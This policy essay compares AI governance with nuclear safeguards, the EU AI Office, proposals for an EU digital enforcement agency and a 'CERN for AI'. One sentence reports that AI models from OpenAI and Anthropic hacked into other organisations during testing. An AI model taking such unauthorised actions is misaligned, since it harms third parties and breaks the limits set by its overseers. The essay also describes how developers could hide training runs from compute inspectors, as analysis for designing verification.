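The IAEA's standards rest on physical quantities. Inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a bomb takes, and they can weigh plutonium without knowing how to design a warhead. An AI standard would have to specify what a model must not be able to do, such as guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and testers would have to check for it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that checking a capability, unlike physical verification, requires an inspector about as capable as the thing inspected. A tester who cannot recognise a sophisticated cyberattack will not notice that a model has planned one. Belfield hopes that testing will produce evidence that governments can agree on. It probably will for dangers that testers already know to look for, but a test that finds nothing dangerous is much weaker evidence than intact seals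 on a plutonium store.

Accounting is more promising, provided the inspectors count advanced chips. Belfield compares training a model with enriching uranium, with the chips as the scarce input, the data centre as the enrichment plant and the weights as the product. The chips are in some ways easier to trace than nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control club, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Fewer than one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to matter, so a registry could ignore the chips in phones, cars and ordinary computers.

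The comparison fails once training ends. Stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall in a plant's accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no shortfall appears. A developer can also publish the weights, after which there is no stock to guard. Accounting can help inspectors find out who is able to make a frontier model, but not who already has one.

The IAEA learned in the 1990s to check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework on this distinction. An inspector would check that a declaration is correct by visiting a declared data centre and comparing its chips and workloads with the paperwork. Checking that it is complete would require establishing that there were no undeclared data centres. Sales records from a handful of chip makers would help, but a registry that started today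 would miss chips that companies had already sold and moved.

### What an inspector could see of a training run

The EU's AI Act shows what counting compute would involve in practice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. Then:

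10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 289,000 chip-days, or roughly 2,900 chips running for 100 days. The same calculation gives the size of other runs.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-days | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 289,000 | 2,900 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 million | 11,600 |
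| Threshold in the 2023 American executive order | 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| Belfield's projection for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5.8 billion | 58 million |

Belfield reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in a data centre that drew 27 megawatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 2,900-chip run would draw about 5 megawatts. From outside, an inspector could see the building, its power connection and its cooling plant, but many data centres that train no AI use that much electricity. A run just above the European threshold would therefore be fairly easy to overlook, though a five-gigawatt site would be impossible to hide.

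Inside the data centre, the inspector could count the chips, read their serial numbers and see how they were connected. A centre like Meta's could reach 10²⁵ operations using only 18 percent of its chips for 100 days, or all of them for 18 days, so the inspector would also want a record of how the chips' time was used. Over 100 days, 16,000 chips provide 1.6 million chip-days. If the operator declared 1.25 million for serving customers and 50,000 for small experiments, 300,000 would be unaccounted for, slightly more than is needed to reach 10²⁵ operations.

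An operator could hide the run by recording the missing chip-days as time spent serving customers. Remote monitoring would only partly solve this. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that a chip is busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. This protects trade secrets, but the auditor would need further evidence, such as logs, network traffic or interviews with staff, to tell training from ordinary use.

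The developer might also split the run across several sites. In an experiment Belfield cites, training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as training it in one place. If the same were true of large models, ten sites with 290 chips each could finish the run in 170 to 230 days, and each site would draw about half a megawatt. This would inconvenience the developer but would hardly deter a government that wanted to keep the run secret.

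Efficiency gains weaken the threshold more slowly. Suppose that each year, better training methods halve the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ next year, which is below the threshold. After three years it would take 1.25 × 10²⁴, or about 360 chips running for 100 days. If chips could by then sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 145 would be enough.

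Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only the few largest models. This keeps the burden on industry small but ties the rule to the size of the leading models, while the danger may lie in a fixed level of ability that takes less computing power to reach each year. If regulators lowered the threshold to keep pace with efficiency, they would soon be inspecting universities and small companies. The IAEA has a milder version of this problem, since critics want it to lower its figure for plutonium. But physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, and nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI.

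Training compute is also a poor measure of how much a model can do once it is running. A developer can often get better answers from the same weights by letting the model work longer on a problem, and anyone with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. An inspectorate that monitored only training would miss both, so it would also have to monitor the chips that run models, which are found in many more data centres.

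### Inspection, sanctions and the sharing of benefits

Like a nuclear plant, a data centre is large, fixed and expensive, so inspectors would know where to go. Ownership is a harder problem, because governments built most early nuclear facilities, whereas private companies own the leading AI data centres and compete on the work done inside them. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield suggests that AI inspectors could open randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment, without examining the models. Companies might accept this, but such visits could not establish whether a model was safe.

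The IAEA depends on the Security Council to impose penalties. Members of a chip agreement could penalise an offender without a Council vote by refusing to sell it chips. Belfield thinks this would hurt quickly, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country cannot reach the frontier by stockpiling them. The offender would still keep the chips and weights it already had, and would have a strong incentive to smuggle in more chips, build its own chip industry or find methods that need less compute. The penalty would also work least well against the United States, because it designs most of the chips and it is hard to see who would cut it off.

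The NPT also offers states something in return for restraint. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful technology with states that accept safeguards. An AI agency could offer chips, supervised access to a model over the internet, or the model's weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for an institution that shares access.

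Reactor fuel and a general-purpose model are dangerous in different ways. A state that wants a bomb still has to enrich low-enriched uranium further, which takes months and requires equipment that inspectors can look for. A model that helps chemists design medicines may help them design poisons as soon as the recipient has it. Supervised access is safer than handing over the model, because the supplier can refuse requests and close accounts, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier indefinitely. For the agency to have anything to offer, governments would also have to buy access from the companies that own the models, require those companies to provide it, or build models of their own.

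### The 2025 review of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear experience. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched the web, the preprint server arXiv and two academic databases for English-language articles, preprints and reports that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "CERN". She then scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses such as autonomous weapons.

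The works fell into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The last group was the most optimistic and held that regulators could adapt proven methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit.

Most analyses of international institutions stressed both the attractions and the limits of an IAEA for AI. Their criticisms include the speed of AI development, the difficulty of monitoring software and the lack of any agreement on risk like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many authors preferred to combine functions from several institutions. Several proposed controlling chips. Sastry and colleagues, including Belfield, favour this approach but accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are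 not radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear parallel.

Hatz's central finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can take concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history and learn from plans that failed, and the comparison makes ambitious ideas seem open to discussion. This is a persuasive account of how scholars use the analogy, but it does not show whether an inspectorate would work. The selection of 43 works also favours the analogy somewhat, because an author who thinks nuclear history irrelevant is unlikely to write a study that draws lessons from it. Hatz notes that strong criticism of the IAEA model has also appeared in newspapers and magazines. Many of the selected works still advise against copying the IAEA, which is notable given this slant.

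### Objections and replies

Critics point out that the IAEA has often failed to stop the states it caught. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites some of the same cases in the agency's favour, since inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovered undeclared Iranian facilities in the early 2000s. Both are right, because the inspectors detected the violations but governments then failed to agree on a response that worked. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

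Belfield replies that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful overall, and Backovsky and Bryson argue that the world would have to invent the agency if it did not exist. This is a fair defence of the IAEA but a weaker one of an AI version, because a nuclear programme usually takes years, so late detection still leaves time for diplomacy. The training run in the example takes 100 days, and once it ends somebody can copy the result. An AI inspectorate would need to detect a violation within weeks, and somebody would need the authority to stop the run at once. Belfield describes chips with built-in controls that could allow this, but he puts them in a later phase because engineers still have to develop them.

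International bodies are also slow to build. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025), in *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, could monitor weapons programmes effectively only after the NPT came into force in 1970. She concludes that governments should agree on binding rules and penalties before creating an agency to enforce them. Belfield would create the agency first, as happened with the IAEA. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and it expanded them as governments gained confidence.

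The history supports Belfield on the order of events and de Roucy-Rochegonde on their effect, because the agency came first but was weak until the treaty arrived. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so an AI agency that also took thirteen years to gain strength would miss six to thirteen generations. Backovsky and Bryson, who defend the nuclear model, admit that AI governance cannot wait as long as nuclear governance did. The best answer to this objection comes from the arms-control researcher Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews. He argues that inspecting AI hardware could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if researchers develop the methods before governments need them. Such preparation would shorten the technical work, but the negotiations could still take years.

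Rivalry between the great powers is the hardest problem. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. China could easily see a chip agreement among American allies as another Baruch Plan. Belfield answers that his agreement would be more generous than the export controls already in force, since a country that accepted inspection could buy chips again. But he also expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, partly because of fears about espionage. Such an agency might prevent allies from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it could not tell them what Chinese laboratories were doing, which is what many governments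 would most like to know.

The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA during the Cold War, when they trusted each other very little, and the agency mostly inspected other countries. An AI agency could begin similarly if the United States and China decided to keep powerful models away from terrorists and smaller rivals. This agreement would do little to slow the race between them, and European governments would be among those inspected.

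### What a regional inspectorate could do

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that several overlapping institutions will govern AI, with no single agency in charge. If so, Europe could start with its own inspectorate. Euratom is the obvious model, but it can inspect and penalise companies only because their plants are in its member states. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, where European inspectors have no right to enter data centres.

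Inside Europe, the inspectorate could copy Euratom closely. Operators of large data centres would register their chips and file accounts of chip time, and inspectors would check both. This would make it difficult to hide a large training run in Europe. It would also cover foreign companies that run their models in Europe, including models they had trained elsewhere. Governments could add a chip counterpart to the Euratom Supply Agency, although companies would complain, with some justification, that it slowed down a region already short of chips.

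Because the developers are abroad, the inspectorate would have to rely on their wish to sell in Europe. It could demand records of a model's training and test the model before or after release, all without its staff leaving Europe. A company that refused would lose access to a large and wealthy market, but European customers would also lose the model, so governments would hesitate to impose a ban. The inspectorate would also have no power over a model that a company used only in its own American offices, however capable the model was.

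The Netherlands also has leverage through ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A European authority that controlled exports of these machines could affect AI development everywhere. Because their effects would be so broad, export controls would be a poor way to discipline one company. A ban would first hurt the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that buy the machines, then nearly every AI developer outside China, and the United States would certainly retaliate.

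If governments act on the call European leaders made in autumn 2026 for an international AI institution, a European body with trained inspectors and tested methods could still support it, as Euratom supports the IAEA. Until then, the European body could verify what happens in European data centres, but would have to rely largely on what American and Chinese developers report about theirs.

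## 2023 to 2026: the EU sets up an AI Office inside the Commission instead of an agency

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act provided only for an advisory board. In November 2022 the two members leading Parliament's work on the law, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed replacing it with an AI Office, an independent body with its own legal personality, funding and staff. *The case for an EU AI Agency*, published by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, supported the proposal despite concerns about the budget. The paper cited Euratom and the cybersecurity agency ENISA as earlier European bodies created to deal with new technologies. Parliament kept an independent office in its June 2023 negotiating position.

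The final law kept the name "AI Office" but dropped the office's independence. The Commission set it up by its own decision on 24 January 2024, inside the department that handles digital policy. The Office has no legal personality. Its staff work for the Commission, its money comes from the Commission's budget, and the Commission formally imposes any fine. It was due to start work on 16 June 2024 with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

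Setting up an office inside the Commission was much quicker than founding an agency, and speed mattered because the rules on general-purpose models were a late addition to the AI Act. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, recounts that Parliament and the national governments rushed these rules in after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission already supervised the largest online platforms, so it was an obvious candidate to supervise a small number of mostly American AI developers.

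### Who does what

The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, divides supervision between the Commission and national governments. Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most products that companies build with AI, such as software that sorts job applications.

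The Office has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission. Besides units for safety and compliance, it has one for "Excellence in AI and Robotics", because its mandate includes helping European AI grow. Like the IAEA, it therefore has to both promote a technology and police it.

Each member state has one seat on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps countries apply the law consistently. The 2021 draft would have had the Commission chair the Board. A national representative chairs it instead, but the AI Office still prepares its meetings. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An Advisory Forum represents industry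 and civil society.

National governments have been slow to name their authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that only 3 of the 27 had named both required kinds by early that year. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were still behind schedule a week before the deadline. Governments also made different choices. Spain created a single AI agency, while Finland spread the work among its existing regulators.

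### The Office's powers over models

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

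In the year between, the Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, but Meta refused. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", and dialogue remains the Office's preferred tool.

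If talking to a developer fails, the Office can now compel it to cooperate. Christoph (2026) explains the steps in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Suppose the Office suspects that a new model is good at breaking into computer systems and that its developer tested it carelessly.

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Office demands the technical documentation and test reports. It can punish a developer for withholding them or for giving misleading answers.
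2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the documents do not settle the matter, or the Scientific Panel has raised an alert, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access over the internet or by other technical means, including to the source code.
3. **Order measures (Article 93).** The Office can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce the risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
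4. **Fine the developer (Article 101).** The ceiling is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

The maximum fine is half of what the Commission can impose under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Contested cases under the DSA can also take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the DSA's rules taking effect in August 2023, but reached its first infringement decision only in December 2025. A model could be obsolete by the end of a case that long, so the Office's power to restrict sales may matter more than its fines.

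### What changed in 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dates from 8 July 2026. It postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not change the timetable for the rules on AI models, and it gave the AI Office a larger role.

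The Office now supervises AI products whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including AI used by the police, courts and banks.

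For these products, the Office gained powers that look much more like an inspectorate's. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether the investigation is needed. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

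The right of entry covers checks on AI products, and the rules on models contain no equivalent. An inspector could visit OpenAI's Dublin office to check whether ChatGPT manipulates its users, but not how OpenAI assessed the model's ability to help build a weapon. The division is odd because the dangers that led lawmakers to regulate models come mostly from the models rather than the products built on them.

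### Seventy-one people

The Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's reply to Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit has a technical background. The Office's total includes people who fund research or promote the use of AI. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two enforcement units, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

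That is far more than the five people the Commission had planned for its board in 2021. It is still a small staff for the Office's workload, which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts at well over 100 responsibilities, and AI companies compete for the same experts. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people work on supervising models by 2030. The 2026 amendments promise the Office "adequate resources" but give no figure and leave the decision to the ordinary budget process.

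The shortage forces the Office to set priorities, and people disagree about what they should be. In Bertuzzi (2026), *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that if the Office focuses only on cyberattacks and loss of control, it will neglect discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the Office to follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators and avoid "niche concerns".

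### How this compares with an inspectorate

| | IAEA | Euratom | AI Office, for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | States | Plant operators | Model developers |
| Routine checks | Visits, seals and cameras | Visits, seals and cameras | None required by law |
| Entry to sites | Yes, under agreements with states | Yes | No, but it can demand access to the model |
| Strongest response | Report to the UN Security Council | Take back the operator's nuclear material | Fine the developer, remove the model from the EU market |

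The Office can punish companies more severely than the IAEA can punish states, but it has much less independent knowledge. It keeps no accounts of chips or training runs, so it depends on developers to report large models and can test only models it has been told about. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026), and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Interviews and whistleblowers could expose a false declaration, but they do not replace regular visits.

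In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during testing, which is how the public learned of the incidents. A nuclear-style inspectorate would have had people or instruments on site that might have detected the hacking. But the testing probably took place in the United States, beyond the reach of European inspectors.

### The Meroni doctrine

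Lawyers long thought that the EU treaties ruled out a powerful agency because of a 1958 judgment by the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had delegated a scheme for evening out the price of scrap metal to two bodies in Brussels. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the payments they demanded, and the Court ruled in its favour. It held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision but not wide discretion, because the outside body would then be making economic policy for which the treaty held the High Authority responsible.

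The Court relaxed this rule in 2014. After the financial crisis, EU lawmakers had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. Britain argued that a decision with such large effects on markets required the discretion that *Meroni* prohibited. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only when markets faced a serious cross-border threat that national authorities had not dealt with. Its bans were also temporary, it had to consult other bodies first, and judges could review what it did.

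An agency may therefore use some judgement if the law sets objective conditions and courts can check the result. The EU relied on this in 2024 to create the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will directly supervise 40 large financial groups and can fine them.

Bruegel considers the legal risk fairly low for an AI agency, because the AI Act is mainly a product-safety law and checking products against standards involves little discretion. This argument is convincing for document requests and tests, but less so for deciding whether a frontier model's developer has done enough to prevent a catastrophe, which is the most important question about such a model. Bruegel itself lists this among the assessments that "may involve some subjectivity", and there is no agreed standard yet that would make it technical. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by letting the Commission decide which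 models the rules cover and what counts as adequate protection, and leaving the agency to investigate individual companies.

### The case for an agency

Georgios Pavlidis, a law professor at Neapolis University Pafos in Cyprus, has made the fullest academic case for a separate AI agency. *Guardians of the Digital Frontier* (Pavlidis, 2024) compares three arrangements: national supervision under common rules, national supervision with an advisory EU board, and an EU agency that supervises some companies itself. Pavlidis prefers the agency because even identical rules produce unequal protection if some national supervisors are weaker than others, and companies can then settle where supervision is weakest.

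He models the agency on banking supervision, where the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's most important banks since 2014 and national authorities handle the rest. An AI agency would likewise directly supervise high-risk companies, help national supervisors and bring their methods closer together. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, written after the AI Office was set up, Pavlidis (2025) argues that a stronger body would still make policy more coherent, assess risks better, help the EU cooperate with other countries and support its technological sovereignty, or independence from foreign suppliers.

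The banking comparison has a legal weakness, since the EU treaty established the ECB and expressly allows it to supervise banks. Pavlidis' argument about fragmentation applies mainly to the AI products that 27 countries supervise. The AI Act already makes the Commission the single European supervisor for frontier models, so an agency would have to improve on the Commission in some other way, most likely by being more independent.

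Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's parliamentary office, and the technology analyst Maria Koomen made that argument in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* on 1 September 2026. They count 171 EU digital laws and 315 EU-level bodies that help carry them out. The Commission drafts these laws, enforces many of the most important ones and evaluates the results, while also negotiating with the United States over trade and security. Zenner and Koomen say that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats, and that its president personally held back a fine on Google in early 2026.

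The proposal has three steps. A forum of existing regulators would start in 2027 and share information. A Digital Enforcement Agency would follow under the EU's 2028–2034 budget and enforce the AI Act, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, with a limited role in data protection. Treaty changes would later make such agencies fully independent. The Commission would still decide which models pose systemic risk, but the agency would investigate, inspect and fine companies. Its chair and five other full-time board members would serve fixed terms, and fees from the companies it supervises would cover part of its costs.

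Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why an agency's independence could help against foreign pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the EU gains 2 and the United States loses 1 when the EU enforces a rule, and that each side loses 5 in a trade war. If the United States credibly threatens tariffs whenever the EU enforces, the Commission gets 2 − 5 = −3 by enforcing and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. If an independent agency decides instead, the Commission has no concession to offer. Tariffs would then leave the United States with −6 instead of −1, so it would gain nothing by imposing them.

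The logic is sound within its limits, but the game leaves out the legislature. A foreign government that cannot influence an agency can still press the EU to weaken the law. The Commission also does not always give in to such pressure. It moved to fine Google under the Digital Markets Act in the summer of 2026. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as a similar attack on American business.

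### What an agency would cost

Bruegel accepts the case for independence but advises against an agency for the AI Act for now. It would start with the DSA, where political pressure is greatest and the rules are more settled. Lawmakers amended the AI Act weeks before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that the Act predates the widespread use of AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. While the rules keep changing, the people who draft them benefit from working beside the people who enforce them. Zenner and Koomen reply that the rules will have been in force for two years by 2028. The Commission will have some experience by then, but there is little reason to expect AI to have stabilised.

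Delay is a more concrete drawback. Judging by AMLA, Bruegel expects a new agency to take three to four years to set up. If lawmakers passed the founding act in 2028, the agency would be ready in 2031 or 2032. By then, developers might have released two to four more generations of frontier models. The AI Office would have to keep working in the meantime, with its best staff unsure where their jobs would go.

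To save time and money, Zenner and Koomen would convert the Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU spending programmes. They say this would need no new agency and no standalone legislative proposal. But their detailed plan requires a founding act, because an executive agency cannot legally punish companies. It also requires amendments to several digital laws. The conversion would provide offices and administrators, but governments would still have to negotiate nearly everything that makes a new agency controversial.

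The agency would need 450 to 500 staff, based on AMLA's ratio of ten employees per supervised company. About 140 would work on general-purpose models and data, covering 10 to 14 companies. The AI Office's safety unit now has three or four people per company for a group that size. Zenner and Koomen expect about 350 staff to come from the Commission, which makes the plan look cheap, but that figure includes posts that are planned and not yet filled. The Commission would also need to keep some AI experts to write policy and decide which models the rules cover, so it would compete with the agency for scarce staff.

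The member states may be the largest obstacle to a new agency. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Brussels and national governments have both resisted giving up regulatory powers, and that the governments do not want to pay for an expensive new body. Ireland guards its role as the European base of most large American platforms, and Germany defends the powers of its federal and state authorities. However, ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025, and France has criticised the Commission for doing too little.

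Under the AI Act, the Commission has until August 2028 to review the AI Office's powers and resources, and until August 2029 to report on whether the EU needs a separate agency. In the second review, the Commission will be judging whether to give up part of its own job. Governments are due to settle the 2028–2034 EU budget before either review is finished, so a 2029 recommendation for an agency would have no planned funding unless they set money aside in advance.

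## 2024 and early 2025: the case for pooling European resources in a CERN for AI

The AI Office mostly supervises models that American companies build, and an independent agency would do the same. In 2024 researchers and politicians argued that Europe also needed a public laboratory to build its own models. They revived the comparison with CERN that Gary Marcus and the CLAIRE network had made several years earlier, and added budgets and organisation charts.

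### The coordination argument

Supporters of a joint laboratory rely on an argument about costs, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI has large fixed costs. A developer has to pay for chips, data centres and researchers before a model earns anything, and half the money does not buy half a frontier model.
2. No European government will pay these costs alone, because the project would cost more than it is worth to any one country.
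3. If 27 governments run small programmes instead, they pay for the same work many times over, and none of the programmes is big enough to succeed.
4. European states must therefore pool their resources or depend on models that others build.

Suppose a project costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of five states. Any state that built it alone would lose 20, so none does. If all five split the cost equally, each pays 6 for something worth 10, and their combined gain is 20.

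Each state would gain even more if only the other four paid. Those four would each pay 7.5 for a net gain of 2.5, while the fifth would get the full 10 without paying. But if two states tried to free-ride, the other three would each pay 10 for no net gain, so the project would probably collapse. To prevent free-riding, governments can agree that nobody pays until everybody has committed, or they can deny the results to countries that do not contribute. CERN can't withhold much from non-contributors because it publishes its research.

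The five states also have to agree on a site. Each government wants to host it, because the host gets the construction contracts and jobs, and probably the start-ups that grow up nearby. An easy compromise is to build a small site in each country, but if the five sites cost 45 in total, the joint gain falls from 20 to 5. Splitting AI training across sites also slows it down, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data.

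*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example of money spread too thinly. In the Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC), 16 governments want to train language models in their own languages with a total budget of under €100 million, or about €6 million per country. A viewpoint article in Science|Business blames the Commission, arguing that it hands research money back to member states when it should concentrate it. *Forge Ahead or Fall Behind* (Balland and Renda, 2023) cites Airbus and the Ariane rockets as past successes of European industrial policy.

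The example assumes that the finished project is worth 10 to each state. If it were worth only 5, the five states would pay 30 for a total benefit of 25, and pooling would only spread the loss. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for an AI laboratory, and most of the disagreement about the idea comes from different guesses at that figure.

### Von der Leyen's promise and Draghi's evidence

On 18 July 2024, before Parliament re-elected her as Commission President, Ursula von der Leyen presented her programme, *Europe's Choice*. In it, she promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". She also promised start-ups access to supercomputers through "AI Factories" and a strategy to get industry and public services to use AI, according to UKRO's *Ursula von der Leyen Re-elected as European Commission President* (2024).

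The promise was ambiguous because research councils and CERN work differently. A research council usually gives grants to scientists, who stay at their own universities. The European Research Council, which von der Leyen also promised to expand, works this way. CERN builds its own machines and brings scientists to them. A government could support a research council for AI but refuse to pay for a CERN, which would cost far more.

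In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which von der Leyen had requested. He found that real disposable income per person had grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU since 2000, mainly because European productivity had grown more slowly. He also reported that American developers had built around 70 percent of AI foundation models since 2017 and that three American companies held over 65 percent of the world cloud market. He thought Europe had probably lost the cloud market for good but still had an opportunity in AI (Kroet, *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi*, 2024). He warned that the EU might otherwise become "completely dependent on AI models developed abroad" (heise online, *Draghi competition report*).

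Draghi also compared research funding in the EU and the US. Relative to GDP, European companies spent about half as much on research and innovation in 2021 as American ones, a gap of around €270 billion. The Pathfinder, the EU's main fund for early-stage technology, had €256 million for 2024, compared with $4.1 billion for DARPA, the American defence research agency.

These figures show that Europe is behind and that its public programmes are small. They are weaker evidence for a joint laboratory, because the €270 billion gap is in spending by companies, and private companies built the leading American models. Draghi therefore called for market reforms as well as better public research. Even so, von der Leyen asked two incoming Commission vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, to turn her promise into a plan.

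### The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations produced the most detailed design. Juijn and colleagues set out the laboratory's purpose and budget in 2024. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues added its organisation, membership and legal form in *Building CERN for AI*, published around the end of January 2025.

The laboratory would aim to develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning models that are reliable, secure and open to public scrutiny, and to speed up useful applications. Juijn and colleagues advise against trying to beat American companies using the same methods, because those companies have better infrastructure and years of unpublished know-how. They propose that the laboratory fund three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect. One might study what happens inside a model, and another design models with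 mathematical limits on their behaviour. The laboratory would still train large models, partly to earn money and partly to gain experience.

Petropoulos and colleagues borrow much of the research structure from DARPA. A programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before experts, then have five to seven years to carry it out, with wide freedom to hire people and award grants. Most programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe, while teams at a central site would handle sensitive work and the largest models. At least a quarter of spending on staff and compute would go to basic research, so quick commercial projects could not crowd it out. The laboratory could be worth its cost even if only about one programme in ten succeeded, provided the successes were large enough.

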